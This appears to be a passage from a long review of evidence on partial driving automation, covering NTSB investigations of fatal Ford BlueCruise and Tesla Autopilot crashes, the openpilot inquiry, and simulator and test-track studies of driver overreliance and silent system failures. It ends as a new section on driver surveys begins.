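Studies of General Motors cars with Super Cruise have had mixed results. One found no meaningful difference in highway rear-end or lane-departure crashes between cars with and without the system. In another, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually or with cruise control alone, under similar conditions. The second study is more informative about the system itself because it measured actual use. But a driver who doesn't notice a hazard won't brake hard for it, so less hard braking doesn't necessarily mean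 fewer crashes.

Even a very effective system would prevent only a limited share of all crashes. Cicchino calculates that rear-end collisions and unintended lane departures on interstates made up only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021. If every car had partial automation and drivers used it for half their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of police-reported crashes, and emergency braking and lane keeping would already prevent some of those.

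## Crash investigations

A federal crash report may show little more than that a driver assistance system was on. Investigators can learn far more by removing the recorders from the car, measuring sight lines, requesting phone records and examining the filaments in the other vehicle's light bulbs. They can then work out how a particular crash happened, but not how often such crashes happen, because they study only some crashes and no drives that ended safely.

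In March 2026, the NTSB published a report on two fatal crashes in which a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle while its driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in hands-free mode. That mode works only on highways that Ford has mapped and approved, at up to 80 mph, and a camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. In both crashes, neither the car nor the driver braked or steered before impact.

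### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, a Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit is 70. It hit the back of a 1999 Honda CR-V that had stopped in the lane, and the Honda's driver died. Traffic was sparse, and the road was dry and lit. A driver would have had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at 75 mph. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, by her estimate 5 to 15 seconds before the crash.

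The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. NTSB investigators calculated that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. His final glances at the road were too short for him to recognise the hazard but long enough to reset the timer for the next alert.

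The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention and did not recall any alerts, although the data show two. Police saw no signs that he was intoxicated. He had bought the car new and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles, so the NTSB ruled out inexperience with the car as a factor. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

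The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation display, which it attributed to overreliance on BlueCruise. Contributing factors it listed were the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane, possibly because its driver was drunk.

### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. One was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car.

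The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. She had entered hands-free mode less than 90 seconds before the crash, and the car alerted her to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. For the last 5 seconds, the monitoring system classified her as looking ahead, but its camera had photographed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators found that the system classified drivers looking at a phone in that position as looking at the road.

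This car also recorded what its radar and camera together detected in the final 2 seconds:

| Time before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the sensors |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle about 233 feet ahead and 15 feet or more to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | None |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle 26 feet ahead, still with a confidence of 0 |

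The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The Ford's camera never identified a threat, so the late detection of the Elantra most likely came from the radar alone. The car requested a forward collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help, and did not record whether the warning sounded.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distracted, likely by a phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors. It did not list the car's failure to detect the Elantra in time, although it listed the equivalent failure in the San Antonio crash.

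The NTSB concluded that both drivers had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and begin to avoid it. This conclusion is convincing for San Antonio, but less so for Philadelphia. The shape of the road limited the view of the Elantra to about 524 feet, or 5 seconds at the Ford's speed, and the Genesis may have blocked that view for part of the time. Because the recording covers only 2 seconds, investigators could not tell when the Genesis moved out of the way. The Genesis driver, who was not reported to be distracted or impaired, avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers.

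At 45 mph, the Ford's driver would have had nearly 8 seconds. Speed may therefore have mattered as much as attention, and a sober driver watching the road at 72 mph might still have hit something.

### Why the cars did not brake

Ford designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the Mach-E is travelling above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving, so the restriction does not apply to one that brakes to a halt while the sensors are tracking it.

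Hands-free mode works up to 80 mph, but the cruise control disregards stationary vehicles between 65 and 80 mph. It would therefore have disregarded them even for a driver travelling at the 70 mph limit on Interstate 10, a road Ford had approved for hands-free driving.

Ford told the NTSB it was concerned about false alarms. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up reflections from overpasses and bridge supports. At higher speeds the car has to select its target from further away, so it is more likely to select the wrong object. If it then brakes hard for a sign or a bridge, it may endanger the traffic behind. Ford believes its approach to this risk is consistent with that of the rest of the industry.

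Cars pass far more signs and bridges than stopped vehicles, so even a small error rate could cause a lot of unnecessary braking. This is a real trade-off, but it does not explain why Ford left the 65 mph threshold out of the owner's manual, which does warn that adaptive cruise control is not a crash warning or avoidance system.

Automatic emergency braking is supposed to provide a second layer of protection. According to Ford's manual, it works for moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, with a caution about vehicles without tail lights at night. The system brakes only when the camera and radar combined give high confidence, because an unnecessary emergency stop is more dangerous than an unnecessary warning. In the Philadelphia crash, braking required a confidence of 5, but the recorded value was 0. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this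 type to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes.

The NTSB largely accepted this explanation. When Ford built these cars, the US government tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 25 mph, and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tested it up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E had done well in both sets of tests, but neither showed how it would perform above 70 mph. The NTSB therefore described the failures as "not unexpected".

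The NTSB mainly objected to how Ford had designed BlueCruise around these limits. Drivers could turn off emergency braking while using hands-free mode. They could also leave off the function that adjusts cruising speed to the posted limit, or set it to allow 20 mph over. In the Philadelphia work zone, that setting would still have allowed 65 mph. The NTSB considered it ineffective to rely on drivers to understand the sensors' weaknesses and judge the risk of speeding.

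The NTSB recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and apply stricter speed tolerances. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would base the maximum speed of such systems on what they can handle. It did not ask Ford to remove the 65 mph threshold or to disclose it in the manual. This omission is surprising, since disclosure would take little effort and would help owners allow for the limit, though it might not have changed what either driver did.

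From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least to apply the brakes at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car braking at full force from 62 mph needs about 146 feet to stop. If the Ford in the San Antonio crash had begun braking from 74 mph at that distance, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. The NTSB cites research in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. Euro NCAP now tests cruise control against stationary vehicles at up to 81 mph.

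There is only weak evidence that the 65 mph threshold was to blame for the two crashes. The threshold makes a difference only once the car has detected something. In Philadelphia that happened 0.4 seconds before impact, when cruise control could have done almost nothing even without the threshold. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the sensor data saved nothing from the crash, so nobody knows whether the car detected the Honda and disregarded it, as Ford intended, or never detected it. The NTSB wrote of an "inability" to detect and respond, which fits a limit of the sensors better than a decision by Ford's engineers, but the surviving data rule out neither.

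### How a coder might classify San Antonio

The San Antonio crash is much better documented than any of the events Kim and colleagues describe, but it would still be hard to place in their table of system responses and misuse.

| Question | One defensible answer | Another defensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the threat within the system's design? | No. Ford designed cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at this speed. | Yes. The manual describes emergency braking as working for stationary vehicles, and most owners would expect a hands-free system to brake for a car in its lane. |
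| Did the system warn the driver? | No. There is no record of a warning about the Honda. | Yes. The car told him to look at the road 8 seconds before impact. |
| Was the driver misusing the system? | Yes. He was looking at a screen, and Ford tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times. | No. He was on an approved road in clear weather, in a mode that allows hands-free driving, and the monitoring system rated him as attentive. |

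A coder who judges by Ford's design would classify this as a threat outside the system's design. One who judges by the manual or an owner's expectations would classify it as a silent failure, and one who accepts any alert shortly before the crash would record that the system warned the driver. Each could also decide either way on misuse, so the same crash could go into any of six of the eight main cells in Kim and colleagues' table. Only six of their 47 events were silent failures, so three such decisions could raise or lower that number by half.

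It is also uncertain whether a forward collision warning sounded, because the only module that would have recorded one failed to save its data. The driver's memory does not settle the question, since he had forgotten the two alerts about his gaze.

The NTSB used the word "misuse" in its probable cause for the Philadelphia crash. For San Antonio, it used only "overreliance" and described the driver as disengaging within the limits that the monitoring system allowed. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, overreliance is a form of misuse. Under Russell and colleagues' narrower definition, which leaves out secondary tasks, nothing about the road or the weather would make the use improper. Their rule against taking both hands off the wheel makes little sense for a system that Ford sells as hands-free.

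"Silent failure combined with distraction" seems the most useful description, provided that "silent" refers to the Honda rather than the driver's gaze. It bases the assessment of the system on what its owner could have known, and it includes both parts of the explanation. If the driver had watched the road for even half of those 12 seconds, he would probably have changed lanes, as the driver ahead did. Timely braking by the car could also have made his inattention harmless. Both failures were necessary for the crash, so it makes little sense to assign a percentage of the blame to each.

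### Four earlier investigations

The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* summarises its investigations of four crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The first, in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, was also the first fatal US crash with partial automation on. The car struck the trailer of a truck that was crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected force from the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time.

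In January 2018, a Tesla in Culver City, California, ran into the back of a fire engine that was partly blocking its lane. Two months later in Mountain View, California, another Tesla left its lane, entered the triangular area between the highway and an exit, and hit a crash cushion that an earlier collision had damaged. The driver, who died, had been playing a game on his phone. Unlike in the other cases, the car moved out of its lane toward the obstacle, so the problem was with steering as well as detection.

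The fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. A Tesla on Autopilot again struck a trailer crossing a highway. Both roads had cross traffic, so drivers had to expect vehicles from the side. In all four cases, the NTSB examined the system's limits and drivers' overreliance on it.

In all of these crashes, as in the two Ford crashes, neither the car nor the driver responded in time to a large, visible obstacle. Each time, the NTSB included inattention or distraction due to overreliance in the probable cause, but its evidence of inattention varies in strength. In Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach, the drivers had enough time to respond to an obvious hazard but did not, and the NTSB inferred that they had disengaged. This inference is reasonable, but the drivers may have seen the obstacle and expected the car to brake, as may also have happened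 in the crashes at emergency scenes. The gaze data from San Antonio are much stronger evidence because they show where the driver was looking before the crash.

After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using partial automation in unsuitable conditions and to develop a better way to check drivers' attention than measuring force on the steering wheel. Ford was not among the six because it did not yet sell such a system, but it later built both safeguards into its hands-free system, BlueCruise. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes show that a driver can still stop paying attention on an approved road while a camera monitors them.

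These two crashes do not show that the safeguards are useless, because when an alert makes a driver look up and brake in time, there is no crash to investigate. Ford had reported three fatal crashes with partial automation by the end of 2025, including both of these, but risk cannot be estimated from that count without mileage and a fair comparison with manual driving. The 1,300 feet of Interstate 10 leading up to the San Antonio crash site had 68 crashes in about five years, most of them presumably without automation.

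Case studies are most useful for finding mechanisms that larger datasets miss. Neither the Virginia videos nor the federal crash database would have revealed the 65 mph threshold, because investigators learned of it from Ford. One case is enough to show that such a restriction exists, and engineers can then look for similar ones in other cars.

### First reports and the crash in Katy, Texas

Early accounts of a crash often rely on what the driver told the police. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had been using the car's automated driving. *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), a wire story carried by ABC News, described a Tesla "using an automated driving feature" but noted that the feature's role in the crash was unclear. *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes into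 house, woman killed* (Hemingway and Pereira, 2026) originally referred to "autopilot mode" in its headline, which the outlet later changed to "driver-assist mode".

According to NTSB's preliminary report of July 15, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data showed that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, not Autopilot, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and went straight on at a junction where the road ended and drivers had to turn right. This matched what a Tesla executive had posted in June, according to *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026).

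The first reports correctly said that the driver had switched the system on, but they gave the impression that software had driven the car into the house. The headline of the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) is a fair reading of the pedal data, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The published data do not show why the driver pressed the pedal or whether he believed the car was still in control.

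Police arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge about two weeks after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). The final report will take 12 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, so it may not appear until 2028.

The Katy crash could still count as one with partial automation on. The NTSB has not published the time of the override, but if it came within 30 seconds of the impact, the window set by the federal reporting order, the crash belongs in the same category as the one in San Antonio. That would be so even though the San Antonio driver did nothing before the impact and the Katy driver had the accelerator to the floor.

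Early official accounts can mislead too. In its preliminary account of San Antonio, the NTSB relayed a witness's report that the Honda's tail and hazard lights were off. The final investigation found that at least some of its lights were probably on. Police video showed a hazard light flashing after the crash, and a filament in one rear bulb had stretched, which happens when a hot, lit bulb receives a sudden blow. This matters when judging how the driver and the camera performed, because an unlit car on a highway at night is much harder to see.

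### The inquiry into openpilot

In September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into openpilot, open-source driver assistance software from Comma AI. Owners run it on a device that they attach to the windscreen and connect to the car's controls. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes, in which three people died and 11 were injured, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026). Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

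The crashes resemble the earlier ones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, describes all five as crashes into stopped vehicles, while 汽车商业评论 also mentions slow and merging vehicles. The best-documented case appears to be a February 2026 crash in Louisiana. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car that officers had left in the left lane, with its warning lights on, while they dealt with another crash. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died.

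Comma discloses more about this weakness than Ford did. According to IT之家, Comma's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane may affect the performance of openpilot's cruise control, and that the software limits how hard the car can brake. A coder who classifies crashes by the published limits could therefore place the Louisiana crash outside the system's design more easily than the San Antonio crash, although the disclosure made no difference to the people in the back seat.

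Establishing which system was responsible is also harder. In some cars openpilot controls both steering and speed, while in others it only steers and the factory cruise control still does the braking. 汽车商业评论 points out that a device that had power at the time of a crash was not necessarily driving the car. The Toyota in Louisiana was apparently running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that outside developers had modified. Investigators will have to find out whether Comma's software, FrogPilot or Toyota's own system controlled the braking before they can judge whether that system failed.

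## Simulator and test-track experiments

Crash investigators often cannot tell whether a driver who failed to brake was looking elsewhere or saw the obstacle and expected the car to stop. Researchers can distinguish the two by staging the same hazard for dozens of drivers, filming their eyes and hands, and asking them afterwards what they were thinking. In one experiment, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an object in their lane, and nearly all of those who did were looking at the road ahead.

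### Why people supervise reliable automation badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem with automating part of a job. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate. The operator has to do the rest and also watch the machine in case it fails, which is a kind of task people do badly. Operators who seldom do the work by hand also lack the practice they need when they have to step in.

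*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) applies her argument to cars. The better the automation, the less attention drivers pay and the less able they are to take over. The paper cites a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar fields. More automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something went wrong.

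Part of the explanation is the vigilance decrement, a decline in people's ability to spot rare events the longer they watch for them. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes a simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues. Drivers had to press a button when they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously in their lane and ignore vehicles that had stopped safely. With partial automation on, they became worse at telling the two apart over time and raised more false alarms. Manual drivers showed no such decline. Biondi and colleagues found a similar pattern on real roads with a simpler detection task.

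Complacency has more to do with trust. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people tracking and fuel-management tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored for faults. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring for faults was their only task, they caught the failures easily. People seem to neglect monitoring a predictable system when they have something else to attend to, and drivers can usually find other things to attend to on an empty motorway.

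Studies of driving give less consistent results than the theory would predict. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, found several on-road experiments, some of which measured brain activity, in which people new to partial automation stayed as engaged as in manual driving. Studies that relied on drivers' own reports, some of them in simulators, more often found lower engagement. In a Swedish motorway experiment by Ahlström and colleagues, automation made drivers sleepier mainly at night. Drivers therefore seem more likely to supervise poorly when they are tired or the drive is monotonous, and the problem may take longer to develop on a real road than in a laboratory.

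### Watching the road and still hitting the obstacle

Victor and colleagues recruited 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. On a closed track in Sweden, each spent 30 minutes in a Volvo that steered itself and kept its distance almost perfectly behind a robot-controlled car, at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The lead car then swerved around an object in the lane when the participant was about 3 seconds from it. The object was either an inflatable replica of a stationary car or a full rubbish bag. It had also been briefly visible from about 11 seconds away, before the lead car hid it again.

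Thirty participants served as a baseline. The researchers told them to supervise the car and keep their hands off the wheel, but gave them few details of its limits and no reminders. For this group the car braked by itself, and only one driver steered before it braked. These drivers could not use a phone, yet 11 of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

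The other 76 had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the car neither braked nor warned them. All of them received reminders if they looked away for too long. Sixteen had read a two-page manual that described the car's limits. The other 60 had taken half an hour of training, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer. Half of these 60 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

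| Instruction | Obstacle | Had to hold the wheel | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Bag | No | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training | Bag | No | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Training | Car | No | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Training | Bag | Yes | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Training | Car | Yes | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| **All** | | | **76** | **21 (28%)** |

The reminders kept people's eyes on the road. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, these 76 drivers were looking ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the baseline group. Victor and colleagues therefore attribute the crashes to the drivers' mistaken belief, after the car had driven flawlessly for half an hour, that it would deal with the obstacle, despite their training. One driver recalled thinking that "it might handle this". Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared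 with 3.8 for the others.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of the same 76 drivers to time each response. By the moment of impact, about two-thirds of the drivers who crashed had a hand on the wheel, about half had begun to steer, and none had braked. Among the trained drivers, those who had to hold the wheel began steering a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for those who did not have to hold it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

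The experiment does not show clearly whether requiring drivers to hold the wheel affects how often they crash. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 other trained drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes with the hands-on rule to 29 points more. Only seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel in the last 15 seconds, so the most striking finding, that people crashed with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, is based on about seven people.

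Inattention may also have contributed. In the last 5 seconds, about six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed glanced away from the road at least once, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite Tivesten and colleagues, who found that 70% of all the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. The two problems probably reinforced each other, because drivers who trusted the car watched it less and so had less time to discover that they were wrong.

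The trust ratings also need some caution because drivers gave them after the event, and someone who has just hit a rubbish bag may well explain it by saying that they trusted the car. All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust, but so did 25 of those who avoided the object. Some drivers also said that hitting the object in a controlled test probably would not have been dangerous, and two of the five in the manual group who hit the bag had decided not to intervene.

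Victor and colleagues had no group driving manually, so nobody knows how many people would have hit the same obstacle without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator experiment, included that comparison. Drivers using hands-off automation began to respond to hazards later than manual drivers and with less time left before a collision. There was little evidence that they first looked at the hazards later, and the only reported difference in when they first looked may have been due to chance. This supports Victor and colleagues' main point that a driver can see a hazard in time and still act late, as may have happened in some of the Tesla crashes at emergency scenes.

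In the Volvo experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues call the undetected object a system limitation rather than a silent failure because the instructions had disclosed this limitation, but the drivers who waited for the car to brake still experienced it as a silent failure.

### How long drivers take to notice a fault

A system that detects its own limits can prompt the driver to take over. Level 3 automation allows the driver to stop watching the road until that prompt comes. In *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 experiment with simulated Level 3 automation, drivers could read until the car gave a visual alert and an audio prompt, and then had 8 seconds to respond. If the system fails without warning, the driver first has to notice that something is wrong, and the time available depends on the road situation.

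Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured this with steering faults of varying severity. Their participants sat in a simulator while the car followed a bend. A few seconds into each trial the steering developed a constant error, and the driver had to pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over. The researchers compared the time that the car would have needed to leave the road with the time remaining when the driver intervened. On average:

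remaining time = 0.33 seconds + 0.36 × time available

When a silent failure would have taken the car off the road in 4.7 seconds, a typical driver took over after about 2.7 seconds, with 2 seconds to spare. Drivers responded 0.64 seconds later for each additional second available. Reaction time to a silent failure thus depends on the time available, which is one reason why experiments report such different numbers. Listening for target letters in a stream of spoken letters cut the margin by only about 0.1 seconds. The same driver's responses varied more from trial to trial than the averages differed between drivers, so keeping slow drivers away from these systems would not help much.

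The drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but they knew that faults were coming and had little else to do. When Mole and colleagues used the data to simulate plausible failures in real driving, their model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested a fault in which a car with lane centering runs wide on a curve. They had first reproduced it in real cars with Volkswagen and Tesla systems. European rules cap the sideways acceleration that lane centering may apply at 3 m/s². On a curve with a radius of 190 metres, a car travelling faster than about 86 km/h (53 mph) needs more than that to stay in its lane, so it runs wide. In the simulator, 32 people drove nearly 9 km without a fault before they reached such a curve, with another car approaching. The warning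 appeared 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the centre line, which was earlier than in the real cars.

All 31 drivers who had the system on crossed into the oncoming lane and stayed there for 1.9 seconds on average. Twenty-nine of them had their hands off the wheel. They took about 0.4 seconds to start moving their hands, another 0.4 to reach the wheel and begin steering, and 0.65 to turn it as far as they needed. Paula and colleagues put the total at 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 seconds in earlier studies of manual driving. Accident experts use the manual figures when they advise courts on whether a driver could have avoided a crash, so they may expect too much of drivers who used assistance as its maker allowed.

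One participant, who distrusted such systems, took over and steered through the curve manually, so Paula and colleagues go too far in concluding that the drivers could not avoid leaving the lane. The other participants had instructions to use the system, and nothing in the previous 9 km had given them a reason to doubt it.

Most of the extra delay came from moving hands to the wheel. This seems to conflict with the Volvo experiment, where holding the wheel made no clear difference, but the drivers faced different problems. When a car is crossing the centre line, the driver can see the error and only has to correct it, whereas a car approaching an obstacle behaves normally until the moment it should have braked, so the driver may wait even with both hands on the wheel. An experiment by Llaneras and colleagues, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, fits this explanation: when drivers who ignored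 reminders to look at the road then had to hold the wheel, they corrected a silent lane drift more successfully.

Experiments with cruise control show more directly that drivers wait for the car to brake. Paula and colleagues report that Young and colleagues made cruise control fail to respond to a braking vehicle ahead while lane centering was also on. Drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than in manual driving. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers also braked later when adaptive cruise control failed without warning than when they had only ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. They attribute the delay to drivers expecting the car to brake and so letting the vehicle ahead loom larger before reacting. These experiments make it plausible that some drivers in the Virginia study also waited for the car to respond before braking when another vehicle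 cut in.

### When the car brakes for nothing

In a second test with the same 32 people, Paula and colleagues simulated phantom braking, in which automatic emergency braking stops the car for a hazard that does not exist. The system misclassified a vehicle in a turning lane as an obstacle, sounded a collision warning and braked hard while a truck was behind the car. The driver could override the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

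Seven drivers pressed the accelerator before the car stopped. Another seven pressed the brake, nine put a foot on the accelerator but never pressed it, and nine did not move their feet. The seven who succeeded took about 1.9 seconds on average, and five of them hesitated over the accelerator or moved back and forth between the pedals. Half of the participants had read a sheet explaining how to override the system, and they did no better than the others. But the drivers who had read the sheet were also the ones with previous experience of driver assistance, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

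It is debatable whether the other 25 made a mistake. When a car sounds a collision warning and brakes, a driver can reasonably assume something is in the way, and one who learned to accelerate in response might hit a pedestrian. The warning didn't help because it was false. The result gives some support to Ford's concern about false alarms, since drivers are evidently bad at correcting them.

### What drivers take in when they look away

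Several naturalistic studies found that drivers look away from the road for longer with partial automation on. Jalal Eddine and colleagues studied whether these drivers process what they see or merely let their eyes wander. They recruited 27 students and staff at the University of Windsor in Canada, with an average age of 26. Each drove a simulator once manually and once with partial automation, on a straight highway with ten roadside billboards showing well-known logos. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. Afterwards, participants took a surprise test in which they had to say which logos they had passed.

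| | Manual | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the road and mirrors | 65% | 42% |
| Billboards looked at (of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Total time looking at billboards | 3.2 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| Billboards recognised (of 10) | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Share recognised of those looked at | 51% | about 70% |

The drivers noticed what they looked at. This is evidence against inattentional blindness, in which people look at something without noticing it because their attention is elsewhere. Jalal Eddine and colleagues suggest that drivers with less to do are easier to distract, and that paying attention to the roadside could slow their return to driving.

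The higher recognition rate may reflect longer looks. Drivers spent roughly 1.1 seconds on each billboard they looked at with automation on, compared with 0.8 seconds with it off. The eye tracker also seems to have missed many looks, because participants recognised more billboards on average than it recorded them looking at.

The drive contained no hazard, so the experiment did not test whether interest in billboards delays a takeover. Spare attention might even help a driver notice a pedestrian at the roadside. Looking at a billboard carries little risk on a straight road with no vehicle ahead, and the participants might have behaved differently in traffic.

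### Training and displays

Training has had mixed results. The Department for Transport describes a simulator study by Itoh and colleagues in which drivers who learned about the car's displays beforehand took over faster. Yet 16 of the 60 drivers in the Volvo experiment crashed after learning about the exact limitation they would face. No untrained group had to avoid the obstacle without the car's help, so these crashes do not show that the training was useless. DeGuzman and Donmez, whom the Department for Transport also cites, argue that drivers cannot realistically remember every limit while driving. They would rather teach people that the system makes mistakes and that the driver is responsible for dealing with them.

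A display can correct a driver's wrong expectation during a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) notes that very few researchers have tested remedies for such failures, but that projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen has improved drivers' responses. A car that has not detected a stopped vehicle cannot warn the driver about it, but it can still show a planned path that runs straight through that vehicle. The driver has to be looking ahead to notice. More communication does not always help, and the Department for Transport cites one study in which spoken messages failed to improve drivers' awareness of the situation.

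A more radical option is to swap the roles, so that the person drives and the computer stands by to take over if the driver becomes distracted. In a simulator experiment with 91 participants, de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared this arrangement with one in which people supervised the automation. Swapping the roles means that nobody has to watch a reliable machine, but the car must recognise distraction correctly.

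### From the laboratory to the road

In an experiment, unlike a naturalistic study, researchers decide who drives with automation and when, ideally at random. Everyone in the billboard experiment drove both with and without automation, in varied order, so the extra glances cannot be due to drivers choosing automation when they felt like looking around. *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 experiment with 40 people, also controlled drivers' experience of the automation by making it fail either early or late in a drive. In experiments, researchers also count everyone who meets the hazard, including the 72% in the Volvo study who avoided it.

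These advantages apply only to the variables the researchers controlled. Victor and colleagues could decide which drivers had to hold the wheel, but they could not control whether a driver trusted the car, so their strongest finding, which concerns trust, is a correlation.

In experiments with staged hazards, drivers who expect a fault respond faster than they would on a commute. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated trial contained a silent failure that steered the car towards a motorcycle, and the participants knew that the system might cause collisions. This design is useful for studying how people intervene, but it provides little evidence of how often they would fail to notice a fault. Drivers may also be more relaxed in a simulator because nobody gets hurt. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident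 Scenarios* (2025) made its tests somewhat more realistic by putting drivers in two manufacturers' Level 2 cars on a closed track, in situations based on real crashes.

The sessions are also short. One Volvo employee fell asleep within half an hour, but sessions of that length cannot show how drivers change over months of use. Drivers may grow complacent, or they may learn where the car tends to fail. Many of the experiments in the Department for Transport's review used students, university staff or carmakers' employees, who may not resemble the people who buy these cars.

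The 28% crash share applies to a sudden obstacle about 3 seconds ahead, after half an hour without a fault, so it is not an estimate of risk on the road. To turn it into a crash rate, researchers would need to know how often drivers face such a situation with assistance on, which an experiment cannot measure.

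## Surveys of drivers

The drivers who hit the obstacle in the Volvo experiment had trusted the car to deal with it, but the experiment cannot show how many owners believe the same. With surveys, researchers can ask far more drivers directly, but the answers depend on drivers remembering what they do at the wheel and being willing to admit it.

### Regular users of three systems

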